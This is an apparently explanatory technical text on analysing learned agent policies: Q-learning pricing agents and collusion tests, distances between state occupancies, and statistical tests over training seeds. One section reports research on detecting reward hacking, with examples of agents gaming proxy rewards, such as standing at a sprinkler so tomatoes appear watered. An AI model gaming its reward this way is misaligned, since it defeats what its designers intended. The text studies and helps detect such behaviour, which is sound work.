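1. Pick a state without a label and apply $f$ repeatedly until the path reaches a labelled state or one already on the path.
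2. If the path has returned to one of its own states, record the loop as a new attractor.
3. Label every state on the path with the attractor it leads to, and repeat until all states have labels.

This takes one look-up per state, or 225 in total.

A version of the game with only three prices, low (L), medium (M) and high (H), has nine states and shows why unvisited states matter. The table gives three strategies that both firms could follow.

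| Strategy | Attractors | Basins | After one firm cuts its price from H to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge L | (L, L) | All 9 states | No effect on later prices |
| Charge H after (H, H) or (L, L), otherwise L | (H, H) | All 9 states | One period at (L, L), then back to (H, H) |
| Charge H after (H, H), otherwise L | (H, H) and (L, L) | 1 state and 8 states | (L, L) forever |

If play starts at (H, H), the last two strategies produce identical recordings: occupancy of (H, H) is 100%, and the only transition is from that state to itself. The strategies differ only in states that the recordings don't contain.

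### The evidence for punishment

Calvano and colleagues tested how trained agents respond to a price cut by forcing one agent to lower its price for a single period and then letting both follow their policies again. The other agent lowered its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the long-run profit of the agent that made it in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%.

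Calvano and colleagues interpret the drop as punishment and the return as renewed cooperation. After a small cut, both prices fell by more than the cut itself, which they would not expect if the system were only drifting back to its resting point. The agents also priced almost competitively when they had no memory, and so could not respond to a cut, or when they gave little weight to future profits. Across different learning settings, harsher responses to price cuts were correlated with higher profits (correlation 0.76).

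The argument about small cuts is weaker than it seems, because a table of prices doesn't have to be smooth and $f$ can send neighbouring states to very different states. A path can therefore go well below the original cut before reaching the attractor, whether or not the low prices serve any purpose.

### Price rises and scripted opponents

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market for 2 million periods each. The average price index was 0.668, which corresponds to a profit index of about 0.87 if both firms charge the same constant price. The response to one agent's price cut was also much as before. The other agent lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and play returned to the original prices or cycle in 1,006. In 92% of pairs, the cut reduced the profit of the agent that made it.

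They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. The other agent's price fell in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, before both prices returned to their earlier levels. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same pattern. A price rise benefits the other firm, so this response doesn't look like a defence against undercutting. But a strategy that punishes every departure from the usual prices can still deter cuts. In the three-price game, for example, some strategies that keep both prices at M respond to any other price, even H, by dropping to L.

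In another test, each agent faced a scripted grim-trigger opponent that cooperated until the agent undercut it. Of the 2,048 agents, 77% undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation. Against nine scripted opponents, the average index was 0.155. These results show that the agents had no general rule for dealing with an opponent that retaliates, but not whether they punished their own training partners. The agents were also frozen, so they couldn't learn that a new opponent would retaliate.

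Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also compared each agent's responses to its partner's price with the responses that would earn the most in a single period. The average rank correlation between the two was only 0.18. This is weak evidence against punishment, because a punishing firm may also give up current profit.

Finally, they wrote two punishing policies by hand in the same 225-state format. One punished for as long as the opponent kept its price low, and the other never stopped punishing once it had started. Both worked as intended, so the format did not prevent the trained agents from learning such rules.

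### One attractor for the whole state space

In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs (89.3%), all 225 states led to a single attractor. Play in these pairs returns to the same prices after any disturbance, so the return alone does not show that the agents are responding to a deviation and then forgiving it. Calvano and colleagues had similarly found that every state led back to the long-run prices in 92% of runs.

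To check how much of this could occur by chance, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the analysis with 1,024 pairs of agents whose tables contained random values.

| Measure | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Mean share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Forced deviations followed by an exact return | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Mean number of steps to return | 5.14 | 14.08 |
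| Returns that end at a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

The random pairs behave much as theory predicts. If each of $n$ states leads to a next state chosen at random, the expected number of attractors is approximately

$$\frac{\ln(2n) + 0.577}{2},$$

which is 3.3 for 225 states. Since even random policies return to their earlier prices 70% of the time, a return is weak evidence of anything the agents have learned. The trained pairs stand out more for how quickly they return and how high their prices are.

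A single attractor is also consistent with punishment. Eschenbaum and Meylahn studied all 101 Nash equilibria that arise in the three-price game as the discount factor varies. These are pairs of strategies in which neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy. In all 25 equilibria whose largest basin leads to the monopoly price, that basin contains all nine states. Genuine punishment strategies can therefore have the same structure as the trained pairs.

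Comparing trained agents with random tables shows what the state space produces by chance. To see what training changed, trained agents can also be compared with their initial tables. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, each agent's table starts with the values that prices would earn against an opponent choosing at random. These values are the same in every state and are highest for a price of 1.58. Before training, all 225 states therefore lead directly to (1.58, 1.58), which is the only attractor.

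### Cross-pairing

Cross-pairing tests whether agents can coordinate with partners from other training runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made 2,000 random matches with learning switched off and averaged the results over all 225 starting states. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

This last result shows why the choice of starting states matters. Suppose both agents of each original pair had settled on a price of 1.78. Cross-paired agents started at (1.78, 1.78) would stay there, because each would see the same state it saw with its old partner. A test from that state alone would suggest that coordination transfers perfectly.

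Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had already run this kind of test with 20 prices and found that play became competitive. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning each agent had adapted too closely to its training partner. When agents could see only their own previous price, they learned simpler patterns that worked with new partners in some settings. In a later experiment by Eschenbaum and Meylahn, cross-pairing reduced the average profit index from 0.65 to 0.14 and raised the average number of attractors from 1.3 to 2.4.

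Calvano and colleagues also changed the agents' partners, but left learning on. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower index than before. These findings are compatible, because cross-pairing with learning off measures what an agent can do immediately with a new partner, while cross-pairing with learning on measures how quickly the pair can coordinate again. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studies agents that combine a pretrained policy with a rule for adapting it during play.

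Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that nothing survives outside the original pair, but their results suggest that the cross-paired agents kept a tendency to charge low prices in unfamiliar states. Prices drawn at random from the grid would give an average index of 0.5, because the grid is centred halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the cross-paired agents' average was much lower.

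### Why rarely visited states stay untrained

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain their results with a "visitation funnel". As exploration declines, the agents spend more time near the prices they are settling on. Table entries for other states receive few updates, so the policy there remains effectively untrained. This would explain why coordination fails with new partners, who lead play into those states, and why agents don't discover profitable deviations, since they stop trying them.

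Entries that rarely change after early training may be better described as outdated than as untrained. With the learning settings that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, random exploration alone updates each entry about 20 times, which leaves the initial value with only about 3% of the weight. But many of these updates happen early in training, when the other agent is also choosing many prices at random. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that collusion can't be the best response to an opponent that prices at random. Entries that rarely change after this phase could therefore favour low prices even if the agents never learned to punish anyone.

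To test the funnel, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices while keeping training at 2 million periods.

| Prices on the grid | Entries in each agent's table | Average price index |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8 million | 0.23 |

The decline fits their explanation, but the finest grids may not show coordination at all. With 200 prices, at least three quarters of the entries can't be updated even once in 2 million periods. The results for 100 and 200 prices also hardly varied between pairs, and an index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of 1.58, which untrained agents would choose if they started from the original study's initial values. Calvano and colleagues, who trained their agents until the policies stabilised, still found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices.

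### Computing the best deviation

If punishment is what keeps prices high, no deviation should pay. A forced price cut tests only one deviation, but an analyst can test all of them by treating the partner's frozen policy as part of the environment. The other agent then faces a decision problem with 225 states. The highest long-run profit it can earn from state $s$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_p \left[\pi(p, g(s)) + \delta\, V(p, g(s))\right],$$

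where $g(s)$ is the partner's price, $\pi$ is the agent's profit for the period and $\delta = 0.95$ is the discount factor. Dynamic programming solves this equation exactly by updating the values of all states until they stop changing.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best policy against an agent's training partner earned 17.5% more on average than the agent's own policy. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

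A longer plan can raise an agent's profit even when a single price cut lowers it. Suppose an agent normally earns 10 per period. If it cuts its price, it earns 13 that period. Its partner charges a low price in the next period, and the agent's usual response earns only 5 before both return to normal. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cut changes the agent's discounted profit by $3 - 0.95 \times 5 = -1.75$. But if a different response would earn 9 in the low-price period without delaying the partner's return to normal, the agent could alternate between the price cut and that response and average 11 per period.

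By contrast, Calvano and colleagues concluded from their own checks that even a smart opponent would have little scope to exploit the trained agents. In about half of their runs, both agents played a best response in the states they visited. The average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2% in visited states and 1.8% across all states.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that these checks considered only a single change of price, after which the agent returned to its usual policy. If so, both sets of results could be right. If no single change raises profit in any state, no sequence of changes does either, but this doesn't follow if the check covers only visited states. In the example above, the agent's mistake is its response to the low price, which it would never face in normal play. Small gains can also add up. If one change of price could gain 1.8% in every state, repeating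 such changes could gain up to about $1.8\%/(1-0.95) = 36\%$.

Calvano and colleagues' description is ambiguous. They solved a system of linear equations, which fits the single-change interpretation, but they also call the result the best response to the other agent's policy. If they computed full best responses, the two studies contradict each other. Differences in training explain only part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs using the original stopping rule, the best deviation still gained 10.4% on average.

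In both studies, prices fall after one agent cuts its price, a single cut is usually unprofitable, and prices return to high levels from almost any state. Calvano and colleagues treat the response to price cuts and the small losses in visited states as enough to call this a punishment scheme. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require that no deviation be profitable, including plans that pass through unvisited states. The trained agents don't meet that standard, because they deter simple price cuts but not the most profitable deviation.

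### Central states in response graphs

Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, support the punishment interpretation. They studied firms that don't always change prices at the same time. When updates were simultaneous, the response graph had a high-price attractor, and many paths back to it passed through a central low-price state. They write that this state "reveals that the algorithms learn a reward-punishment scheme". The published graphs come from individual runs with four prices and 16 states.

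With simultaneous updates, trained agents' reactions to price cuts formed a group clearly separate from those of untrained agents. This shows that training changed the response, but not that the response makes deviating unprofitable. The test also used only price cuts, so it can't show whether prices pass through the same central state on the way back from a price rise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would also expect a low-price route back to the attractor, but would call it punishment only if it made deviations unprofitable.

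Eschenbaum and Meylahn measured how central a state is by its betweenness, the number of states whose path to the attractor passes through it, including the state itself. In the three-price example, the highest betweenness outside the attractor is 1 when both firms always charge L, and 8 when they punish and then return to H. In 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with 15 prices, this maximum had a correlation of 0.67 with the profit index. Its median was 223 out of a possible 224 among pairs with a discount factor of 0.95 and a profit index above 0.8.

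High betweenness is therefore a useful sign of high profits, but Eschenbaum and Meylahn caution that it doesn't establish collusion. A bottleneck may come from an arbitrary response in a state that agents rarely encountered in training. The count also leaves out prices. If the attractor is a single state that play can enter from only one other state, that state lies on every path to the attractor, whether its prices are low or high. Bottlenecks can also occur by chance, because an attractor state in a large random map has on average only about one entrance from outside its cycle.

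Other learning algorithms and markets provide further evidence that agents can deter price cuts. Frick used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that represents policies with neural networks and can choose any price in a continuous range. In 36% of the tests, the other agent's response made a one-period deviation unprofitable. In the rest, the deviation typically gained only hundredths of a percent. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) studied Q-learning agents that could see whether demand was high or low. When the agents were patient, every price cut tested lost money on average. After a cut, prices stayed low until they reached certain "restart points", from which they quickly returned to their earlier level.

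These tests covered only individual price cuts, so they don't show whether a longer plan would be profitable. It is also unclear how far results for Q-learning apply to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that firms widely use it to set prices.

### Applying the tests elsewhere

The same tests can check explanations of behaviour in other environments. Suppose two agents take strict turns using a shared machine, and an analyst thinks they do so because each would retaliate if the other took an extra turn.

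1. **Start from unvisited states.** The analyst can start play with the same agent having held the machine for several steps. With random policies, the analyst should look for recurrent classes instead of attractors and calculate the probability of reaching each one. If agents have internal memory, changing the environment's state is not enough, and the analyst should reach the new state by forcing actions during play.
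2. **Perturb play in several directions.** The analyst can make A keep the machine for an extra step, then separately make A give it up early. If B reacts in the same way to both, its reaction isn't specific to losing a turn, although it might still deter A from taking extra turns.
3. **Change partners.** If A alternates only with the agent it trained with, the analyst should describe alternation as a convention of that pair. Repeating the test with learning switched on shows whether new pairs can recover it.
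4. **Compare with random and untrained policies.** These comparisons show how often play would return to alternation without any training.
5. **Compute best responses.** If A could earn more by taking extra turns despite B's reaction, fear of retaliation doesn't explain why A alternates.

Exact calculations become impractical as the number of states grows. Three firms with 15 prices and a two-period memory already have $15^6$ states, or about 11 million. The analyst can test a sample of states instead, though the sample may miss an important bottleneck or a small basin. The analyst can also train a new agent against the frozen partner instead of computing an exact best response. If the new agent earns more than the original, a profitable deviation exists. If it doesn't, there may still be a profitable deviation that the new agent failed to find.

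## Measuring differences between policies

An analyst can compare the occupancies and transition matrices of two policies by eye if there are only a few states. With many states or training runs, it helps to reduce each comparison to a single distance. A distance is meaningful only if both recordings use the same abstract states, step length, starting states and type of occupancy. The analyst also needs to know how large a distance chance alone would produce.

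### Distances between occupancies

Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the occupancies of two joint policies. The simplest measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(d_1,d_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s |d_1(s)-d_2(s)|.$$

The total variation distance between two occupancies is the share of time that would have to move to other states to turn one into the other. It is 0 if the occupancies are identical and 1 if the two policies have no visited states in common. In the example of two agents sharing a machine, strict alternation, long turns and the fair coin have the same occupancy, so the distance between any two of them is 0. The monopoly is at a distance of 0.5 from each of them.

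Total variation distance also limits how much two policies' average rewards can differ. If the reward depends only on the state and lies between 0 and 1, moving 10% of the time to other states changes the average reward by at most 0.1. This bound holds for every such reward function, even one the analyst doesn't know. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a looser bound, twice the total variation distance, in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*.

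Machine learning researchers often use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_1 \,\|\, d_2) = \sum_s d_1(s)\log_2\frac{d_1(s)}{d_2(s)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if the first policy visits a state that the second never visits, so a single zero count can make the comparison useless. Smoothing, which adds a constant to each count, makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on an arbitrary choice of constant. For example, if a 10,000-step recording of the monopoly contains no visits to "B holds it", the divergence of strict alternation from the monopoly is 5.6 bits with 1 added to each count and 9.0 bits with 0.01 added.

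The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each occupancy with their average, $m = (d_1+d_2)/2$, which is positive wherever either policy goes:

$$\mathrm{JS}(d_1,d_2) = \frac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_1 \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_2 \,\|\, m).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to 1 bit, and its square root is a true distance. Between the monopoly and strict alternation, it is 0.31 bits. It gives more weight than total variation to states that only one policy visits. With two states, the total variation distance is 0.05 whether one state's share rises from 0% to 5% or from 50% to 55%, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.025 bits in the first case and 0.002 bits in the second. This makes it useful for detecting when a policy starts to enter new states, though total variation is easier to explain.

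Neither measure considers how far apart the states are. Suppose three agents each stand still in a corridor, in cells 1, 2 and 10. Every pair of agents has a total variation distance of 1, although the first two are neighbours. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account by finding the cheapest way to move probability from one occupancy to the other:

$$W(d_1,d_2) = \min_f \sum_{s,u} f(s,u)\,c(s,u).$$

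Here $f(s,u)$ is the probability moved from $s$ to $u$, and $c(s,u)$ is the distance between those states. The plan $f$ must redistribute all the probability in $d_1$ to produce exactly $d_2$. The state with the agent in cell 1 is at a distance of 1 from the state with the agent in cell 2, and 9 from the state with the agent in cell 10.

The Wasserstein distance suits positions, prices and counts, where the distance between two states has a clear meaning. It is a poor choice for categories such as "holding an onion" and "holding a dish". If the analyst treats every pair of different states as one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Exploration in RL*, recommend a distance that reflects the effort of moving between states. They added the horizontal and vertical distances in a grid where agents could not move diagonally.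 In a building with walls, the shortest walking distance would be better, because two cells on opposite sides of a wall can be close together but many steps apart.

All these estimates tend to be above zero even when the two policies are identical. For example, two separate 10,000-step recordings of the long-turns policy have an average total variation distance of about 0.04, because the machine rarely changes hands. Comparing separate recordings of the same policy gives a baseline for judging differences between policies.

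### Comparing transition matrices

A transition matrix has a separate distribution in each row, so the analyst has to decide how much each row should count. A plain average over rows gives a state with three recorded departures the same weight as one with three thousand. It is usually better to weight rows by occupancy:

$$\sum_s w(s)\,\mathrm{TV}\big(P_1(s,\cdot),\,P_2(s,\cdot)\big).$$

The weights $w(s)$ can come from one policy's occupancy or from the average of both policies' occupancies. A row counts only if both policies have data for it, so the analyst should report how much time each policy spends in the states left out.

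Alternatively, the analyst can compare the pair frequencies $d(s)P(s,s')$, the share of steps on which play moves from $s$ to $s'$. These add up to 1 over the whole matrix, so any of the distances for occupancies will work, and states without data cause no difficulty. In the order AA, AB, BA, BB, the long-run pair frequencies for the shared machine are:

- monopoly by A: 1, 0, 0, 0
- strict alternation: 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0
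- long turns: 0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.49
- fair coin: 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25

The table gives the total variation distances. The last column weights the rows by the occupancy of the first policy named.

| Policies | Occupancies | Pair frequencies | Weighted rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly and alternation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Monopoly and long turns | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Monopoly and coin | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
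| Alternation and long turns | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Alternation and coin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long turns and coin | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The last two columns agree when the occupancies are equal, and they differ most in the comparison of the monopoly with the long turns. Under both of these policies, A almost always keeps the machine when it has it, so the weighted difference is only 0.02. The pair frequencies differ by 0.51 because B has the machine half the time under one policy and never under the other. Pair frequencies reflect differences in both how often each state occurs and what happens next, whereas weighted rows measure only differences in what happens next.

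### Relabelling the agents

Suppose A monopolises the machine in one training run and B does so in another. The occupancies are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. If the analyst swaps the names A and B in the second run, the distance is 0.

When agents are interchangeable, the analyst can calculate the distance for every way of matching the agents in one run to those in the other and keep the smallest:

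$$\min_\sigma \mathrm{TV}(d_1,\, \sigma d_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is a relabelling of the agents. The same relabelling has to apply to every state, and to both the rows and columns of the transition matrix. Changing the labels from one step to the next would make strict alternation look like a monopoly. Two agents have 2 possible relabellings, five have 120 and ten have about 3.6 million. For large teams, it is easier to put the agents in a standard order, such as from the largest share of the machine to the smallest.

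Places can be interchangeable too. In the hill-climbing task of Omidshafiei and colleagues, the 27 possible assignments of agents to hills reduce to 10 if the agents are interchangeable. If the hills are also interchangeable, only three remain: all agents together, two together and one apart, or all apart.

*Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows a similar effect among agents within a team. It compares their decisions rather than their occupancies, and lets the analyst choose which feature of the decisions to compare. In one task, agents of different colours had to go to different landmarks. When the feature was an agent's distance from landmark 1, agents of different colours differed about three times as much as agents of the same colour. When the feature was the distance from the agent's own matching landmark, all differences were below 0.01.

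Relabelling agents is a mistake if they have different abilities, roles or owners. For example, if a human and a robot share a machine and one of them never gets to use it, it matters which one. Reporting the distance both with and without relabelling shows how much of the difference between the policies comes from which agent does what.

### How one choice can change most of the occupancy

Policies that choose nearly the same actions can have very different occupancies. Suppose every 100-step episode starts at a fork, where one policy always goes left and the other always goes right. Each policy then spends the remaining 99 steps in its chosen corridor. The policies would act identically in every state except the fork. Averaged over the steps of an episode, the total variation distance between their actions is 0.01, but the distance between their occupancies is 0.99.

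Laidlaw and colleagues give a two-state example in which a small change in the policy affects state occupancy much more than a large one. The agent stays in the starting state until it takes a particular action, which moves it permanently to the other state. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising the probability of that action from 0.001 to 0.05 per step reduces the discounted occupancy of the starting state from 0.91 to 0.17. Raising the probability further, to 1, reduces the occupancy only to 0.01.

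Two policies can also choose very different actions and still have almost the same occupancy. For example, more than half of the actions chosen by Cardiffuni's cyber defender are ineffective "Remove" actions. Replacing them with another ineffective action would change almost none of the transitions.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between occupancies equals the discounted KL divergence between actions, up to a constant factor, if the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text generation by a language model meets both conditions when the state is everything written so far. Few other environments do, because more than one sequence of actions usually leads to the same state.

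### Detecting reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues used occupancy distances to detect reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward by the measure used in training (the proxy) but does badly at what its designers wanted (the true reward). Their method needs a "safe" policy for comparison, which may be mediocre but doesn't exploit the proxy. They tested four environments:

- In a gridworld, an agent should water tomatoes, but standing at a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes appear watered.
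- In a traffic simulator, the proxy rewards a high average speed instead of short journeys. A vehicle can exploit this by stopping on the slip road and holding back the cars behind it, so that traffic on the motorway never slows down to let them in.
- In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewards low insulin costs instead of good health.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy ignores the political cost of restrictions.

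The researchers divided every training run into ten segments. They counted a segment as reward hacking if its policy had a higher proxy reward than the safe policy but a lower true reward. They also used KL divergence to measure how far each segment's policy was from the safe policy, both in its actions and in its occupancy of state-action pairs.

The table shows how well each distance identified reward hacking. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen hacking segment is farther from the safe policy than a randomly chosen segment without hacking. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

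| Environment | Distance between occupancies | Distance between actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Diabetes | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Pandemic | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Occupancy distance did better than action distance in every environment, though only slightly in traffic. In a small version of the tomato task, the hacking policy was closer to the safe policy than the desired policy was when measured by actions, but farther away when measured by occupancy.

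These environments have too many states to count, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish state-action pairs produced by the two policies. If the network is well trained, its output for a pair is close to the logarithm of the ratio of the two occupancies, and averaging this output over the learned policy's play gives the KL divergence. The same technique can be used to compare any two policies whose states are too numerous for a table. The network's estimates can become extremely large for pairs that one policy rarely produces, so the researchers limited its output during training. *Correlated Proxies*, a later version of the work, recommends using the chi-squared divergence between occupancies instead.

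The researchers also trained policies with a penalty for moving away from the safe policy's occupancy. In the diabetes simulation, the best occupancy penalty gave a true reward of about −49,000. The best action penalty and the safe policy both gave −73,000, and training without a penalty gave −599,000.

However, good policies can also be far from the safe one. Suppose the training reward is $J_F$ for the safe policy, $J_O$ for the intended policy and $J_H$ for the hacking policy, and the last two have occupancy distances $D_O$ and $D_H$ from the safe policy. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance, and $D_H$ greater than $D_O$, the intended policy scores highest only if

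$$\frac{J_H-J_O}{D_H-D_O} < \lambda < \frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O}.$$

For example, let the rewards be 5 for the safe policy, 7 for the intended one and 20 for the hacking one. If the distances are $D_O = 1$ and $D_H = 10$, any $\lambda$ between 1.44 and 2 works. If $D_H$ is only 3, $\lambda$ would have to be above 6.5 and below 2, which is impossible.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether a suitable $\lambda$ exists in four gridworlds. The researchers trained safe, intended and hacking policies with ten seeds per gridworld and estimated occupancies from 1,000 episodes. In many cases, no penalty ranked the intended policy first. A large distance from a trusted policy is therefore a good reason to examine what has changed, but the change may be an improvement.

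### The chi-squared test for transition matrices

A distance measures how large a difference is, but judging whether chance could explain it requires a significance test. Anderson and Goodman (1957) derived chi-squared tests for transition probabilities in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, using the same kind of calculation as for ordinary tables of counts.

To compare two policies, the analyst starts by assuming that they have the same transition matrix and estimates it from their combined counts. Let $\hat P$ be this estimate, $M_k(s,s')$ the number of transitions from $s$ to $s'$ under policy $k$, and $n_k(s)$ the number of departures from $s$ under that policy. The expected number of transitions is $E_k(s,s') = n_k(s)\hat P(s,s')$, and the test statistic is

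$$\chi^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\big(M_k(s,s')-E_k(s,s')\big)^2}{E_k(s,s')},$$

leaving out transitions with an expected count of zero. If the assumption is true and there are enough data, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of possible transitions minus the number of states. Lecture notes for the University of Washington's *UW STAT 516/491* (2026) explain the subtraction: each row has to add up to 1, so its last entry follows from the others.

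The approximation is unreliable when many expected counts are small. *Exact goodness-of-fit tests for Markov chains* (2013) describes tests that simulate the statistic's distribution instead. The tests work for one or more sequences.

A more serious problem in comparing training methods is that the test treats every transition as independent evidence. It assumes that all runs of a method share one transition matrix, but in multi-agent learning they often don't. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026) note in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that training runs can diverge even with the same network design and settings.

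Suppose an analyst trains agents to share the machine using two methods, with five seeds each, and records 2,000 departures from "A holds it" in each run. The estimated probabilities that A keeps the machine are:

| Method | Five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.93, 0.94, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.91, 0.94, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 |

Runs of the same method vary so much that a difference of 0.01 between two five-run averages is unremarkable. With 10,000 departures per method, the chi-squared statistic for this row is 9.6 with one degree of freedom (p ≈ 0.002), so the difference between the methods appears highly significant. But the statistic for the lowest and highest runs of method 1 is 81.

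Recording longer episodes makes this worse, because it adds transitions without adding training runs. With ten times as many departures in the same proportions, the chi-squared statistic would rise from 9.6 to 96. The test can be appropriate for comparing two particular frozen policies if the states are Markov, but not for deciding whether two training methods produce different behaviour.

### Permutation tests over training seeds

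A permutation test avoids this problem by treating each training run as one observation, as does resampling by seed. If the two methods produce the same distribution of behaviour, it shouldn't matter which runs carry the label "method 1". The analyst can test this as follows:

1. Calculate the occupancy or pair frequencies for each run.
2. Average them within each method and measure the distance between the averages.
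3. Repeat the second step for every other way of dividing the runs into two groups of the same sizes.
4. Take the share of all divisions, including the original one, whose distance is at least as large as the original distance. This share is the p-value.

Ten runs can form two groups of five in $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ ways. In the example above, the averages differ by at least 0.01 in 164 of these, so the p-value is $164/252 = 0.65$, which gives no evidence that the methods differ.

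The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. Swapping the two groups leaves a symmetric distance unchanged, so the largest distance always occurs at least twice. With five runs per method, the smallest possible p-value is therefore $2/252$, or about 0.008.

| Runs per method | Possible divisions | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

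Three runs per method are too few for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, however different the methods are. With ten runs per method, the analyst can use a few thousand random divisions of the runs instead of every possible division.

If both methods use the same five seeds and the seeds determine something that affects the results, such as the environment's layout, the analyst should swap labels only within each pair of runs that share a seed. This gives $2^5 = 32$ possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is $2/32$, or about 0.06.

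The test can detect a difference only if the chosen distance measures it. Suppose method 1 always produces a monopoly, by A in three runs and by B in two, while method 2 always produces strict alternation. A's average share is 0.6 under method 1 and 0.5 under method 2, a difference of 0.1. All 252 divisions give a difference at least this large, so the p-value is 1, even though no run of one method resembles any run of the other.

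The analyst can solve this by listing the agent with the larger share first in every run. All the monopolies then become (1, 0), and the alternating runs remain (0.5, 0.5). The distance between the averages rises to 0.5. Only the original division of the runs and the same division with the two groups swapped reach that distance, so the p-value falls to 0.008. The analyst must apply the same relabelling rule to all ten runs, whichever method produced them. Choosing the distance or the rule after seeing which one gives the smallest p-value would make the test invalid.

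### Occupancy paths during training

Distances can also show how a policy changes during training. Nkhumise and colleagues treat single-agent training as a path through the space of possible occupancies. Each update moves the policy to a new point, and the length of the move is the Wasserstein distance between the occupancies before and after the update. They calculate two indices from these paths.

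The Effort of Sequential Learning (ESL) is the total length of the path divided by the direct distance from the first policy to the last:

$$\text{ESL} = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} W(d_k,d_{k+1})}{W(d_0,d_N)},$$

where $d_k$ is the occupancy of state-action pairs after $k$ updates. An ESL of 1 means that training took the shortest route. The Optimal Movement Ratio (OMR) is the share of the path's length that comes from updates which reduce the distance to the final policy. Both indices are averages over training runs.

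Suppose an agent stands still in one cell of a corridor, and training changes that cell from 0 to 3, back to 1 and then to 5. The path is $3+2+4 = 9$ cells long and the direct distance is 5, so the ESL is $9/5 = 1.8$. The moves of 3 and 4 brought the agent closer to cell 5, so the OMR is $(3+4)/9 \approx 0.78$.

Nkhumise and colleagues compared several algorithms on a 5 × 5 grid, where an agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. SAC and DQN use neural networks. UCRL2 tries actions that might be good, and PSRL acts on a randomly drawn guess about how the environment works. The table shows results from 40 runs per algorithm, with frequent rewards to guide the agent. The last two columns are for a version where moves had random results.

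| Algorithm | Updates needed | ESL | OMR | ESL, random moves | Runs that succeeded, random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 980 | 9.3 | 0.58 | 445 | 92% |
| DQN | 161 | 12.4 | 0.54 | 458 | 24% |
| PSRL | 34 | 23.2 | 0.52 | 55 | 92% |
| UCRL2 | 61 | 47.2 | 0.49 | 198 | 32% |

On the predictable grid, PSRL needed the fewest updates, but SAC took a more direct path with many small steps. When moves had random results, PSRL had the lowest ESL. In separate tests with Q-learning, ESL was lowest on a small grid with frequent rewards and highest on a 15 × 15 grid with rare ones. ESL therefore also reflects how hard a task is.

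The researchers also tested SAC and another algorithm, DDPG, on Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The OMR was about 0.5 for most of training and rose only near the end. An OMR of 0.5 means that half of the movement is towards the final policy, which is what aimless wandering would produce.

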